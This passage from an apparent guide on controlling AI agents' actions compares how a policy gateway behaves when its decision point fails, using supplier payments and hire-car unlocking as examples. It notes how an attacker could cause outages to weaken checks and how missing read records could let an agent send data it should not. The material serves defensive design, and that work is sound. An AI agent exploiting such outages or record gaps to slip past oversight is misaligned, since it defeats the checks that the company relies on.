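If the decision point fails, the gateway can either refuse every action or allow only those the company considers low-risk. Where regulations require the controls, Kaptein and colleagues accept only the first option. They also recommend backup servers and timeouts that end in a refusal.

| | Refuse everything | Allow low-risk actions |
|---|---|---|
| INV-4471 | Waits | Waits, because €18,400 is above the emergency limit |
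| Preparing new proposals | Stops | Continues |
| An attacker who causes the outage | Delays the company's work | Gets weaker checks for small actions |
| After the outage | Staff clear a backlog | Staff also review what the agents did |

To allow low-risk actions while the decision point is down, the gateway needs rules it can apply on its own. The company might permit payments to registered suppliers of up to €500 each and €2,000 a week in total. The total matters more than the individual limit, because an attacker who can overload the decision point can do so repeatedly. The gateway also needs its shared record of used visas and past payments. If that record is down too, the gateway can't enforce single use or the total, so it should refuse all payments.

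Letting an agent read data during an outage can cause trouble afterwards. If the agent opens the price file while nobody is recording its path, a later check may let it email a supplier because there is no record that it read the prices. When the service returns, the decision point should treat the agent as having read everything it could reach, or end the session and start a new one.

When the decision point is down, refusing everything is the better choice for supplier payments. At 40 invoices in a 40-hour week, a four-hour outage delays about four of them, and few suppliers would notice. But if an agent unlocks hire cars, refusing every request could leave customers stranded at night. The rental company would do better to let the agent use a stored list to unlock cars for existing bookings, while refusing new bookings and refunds until the decision point is working again.
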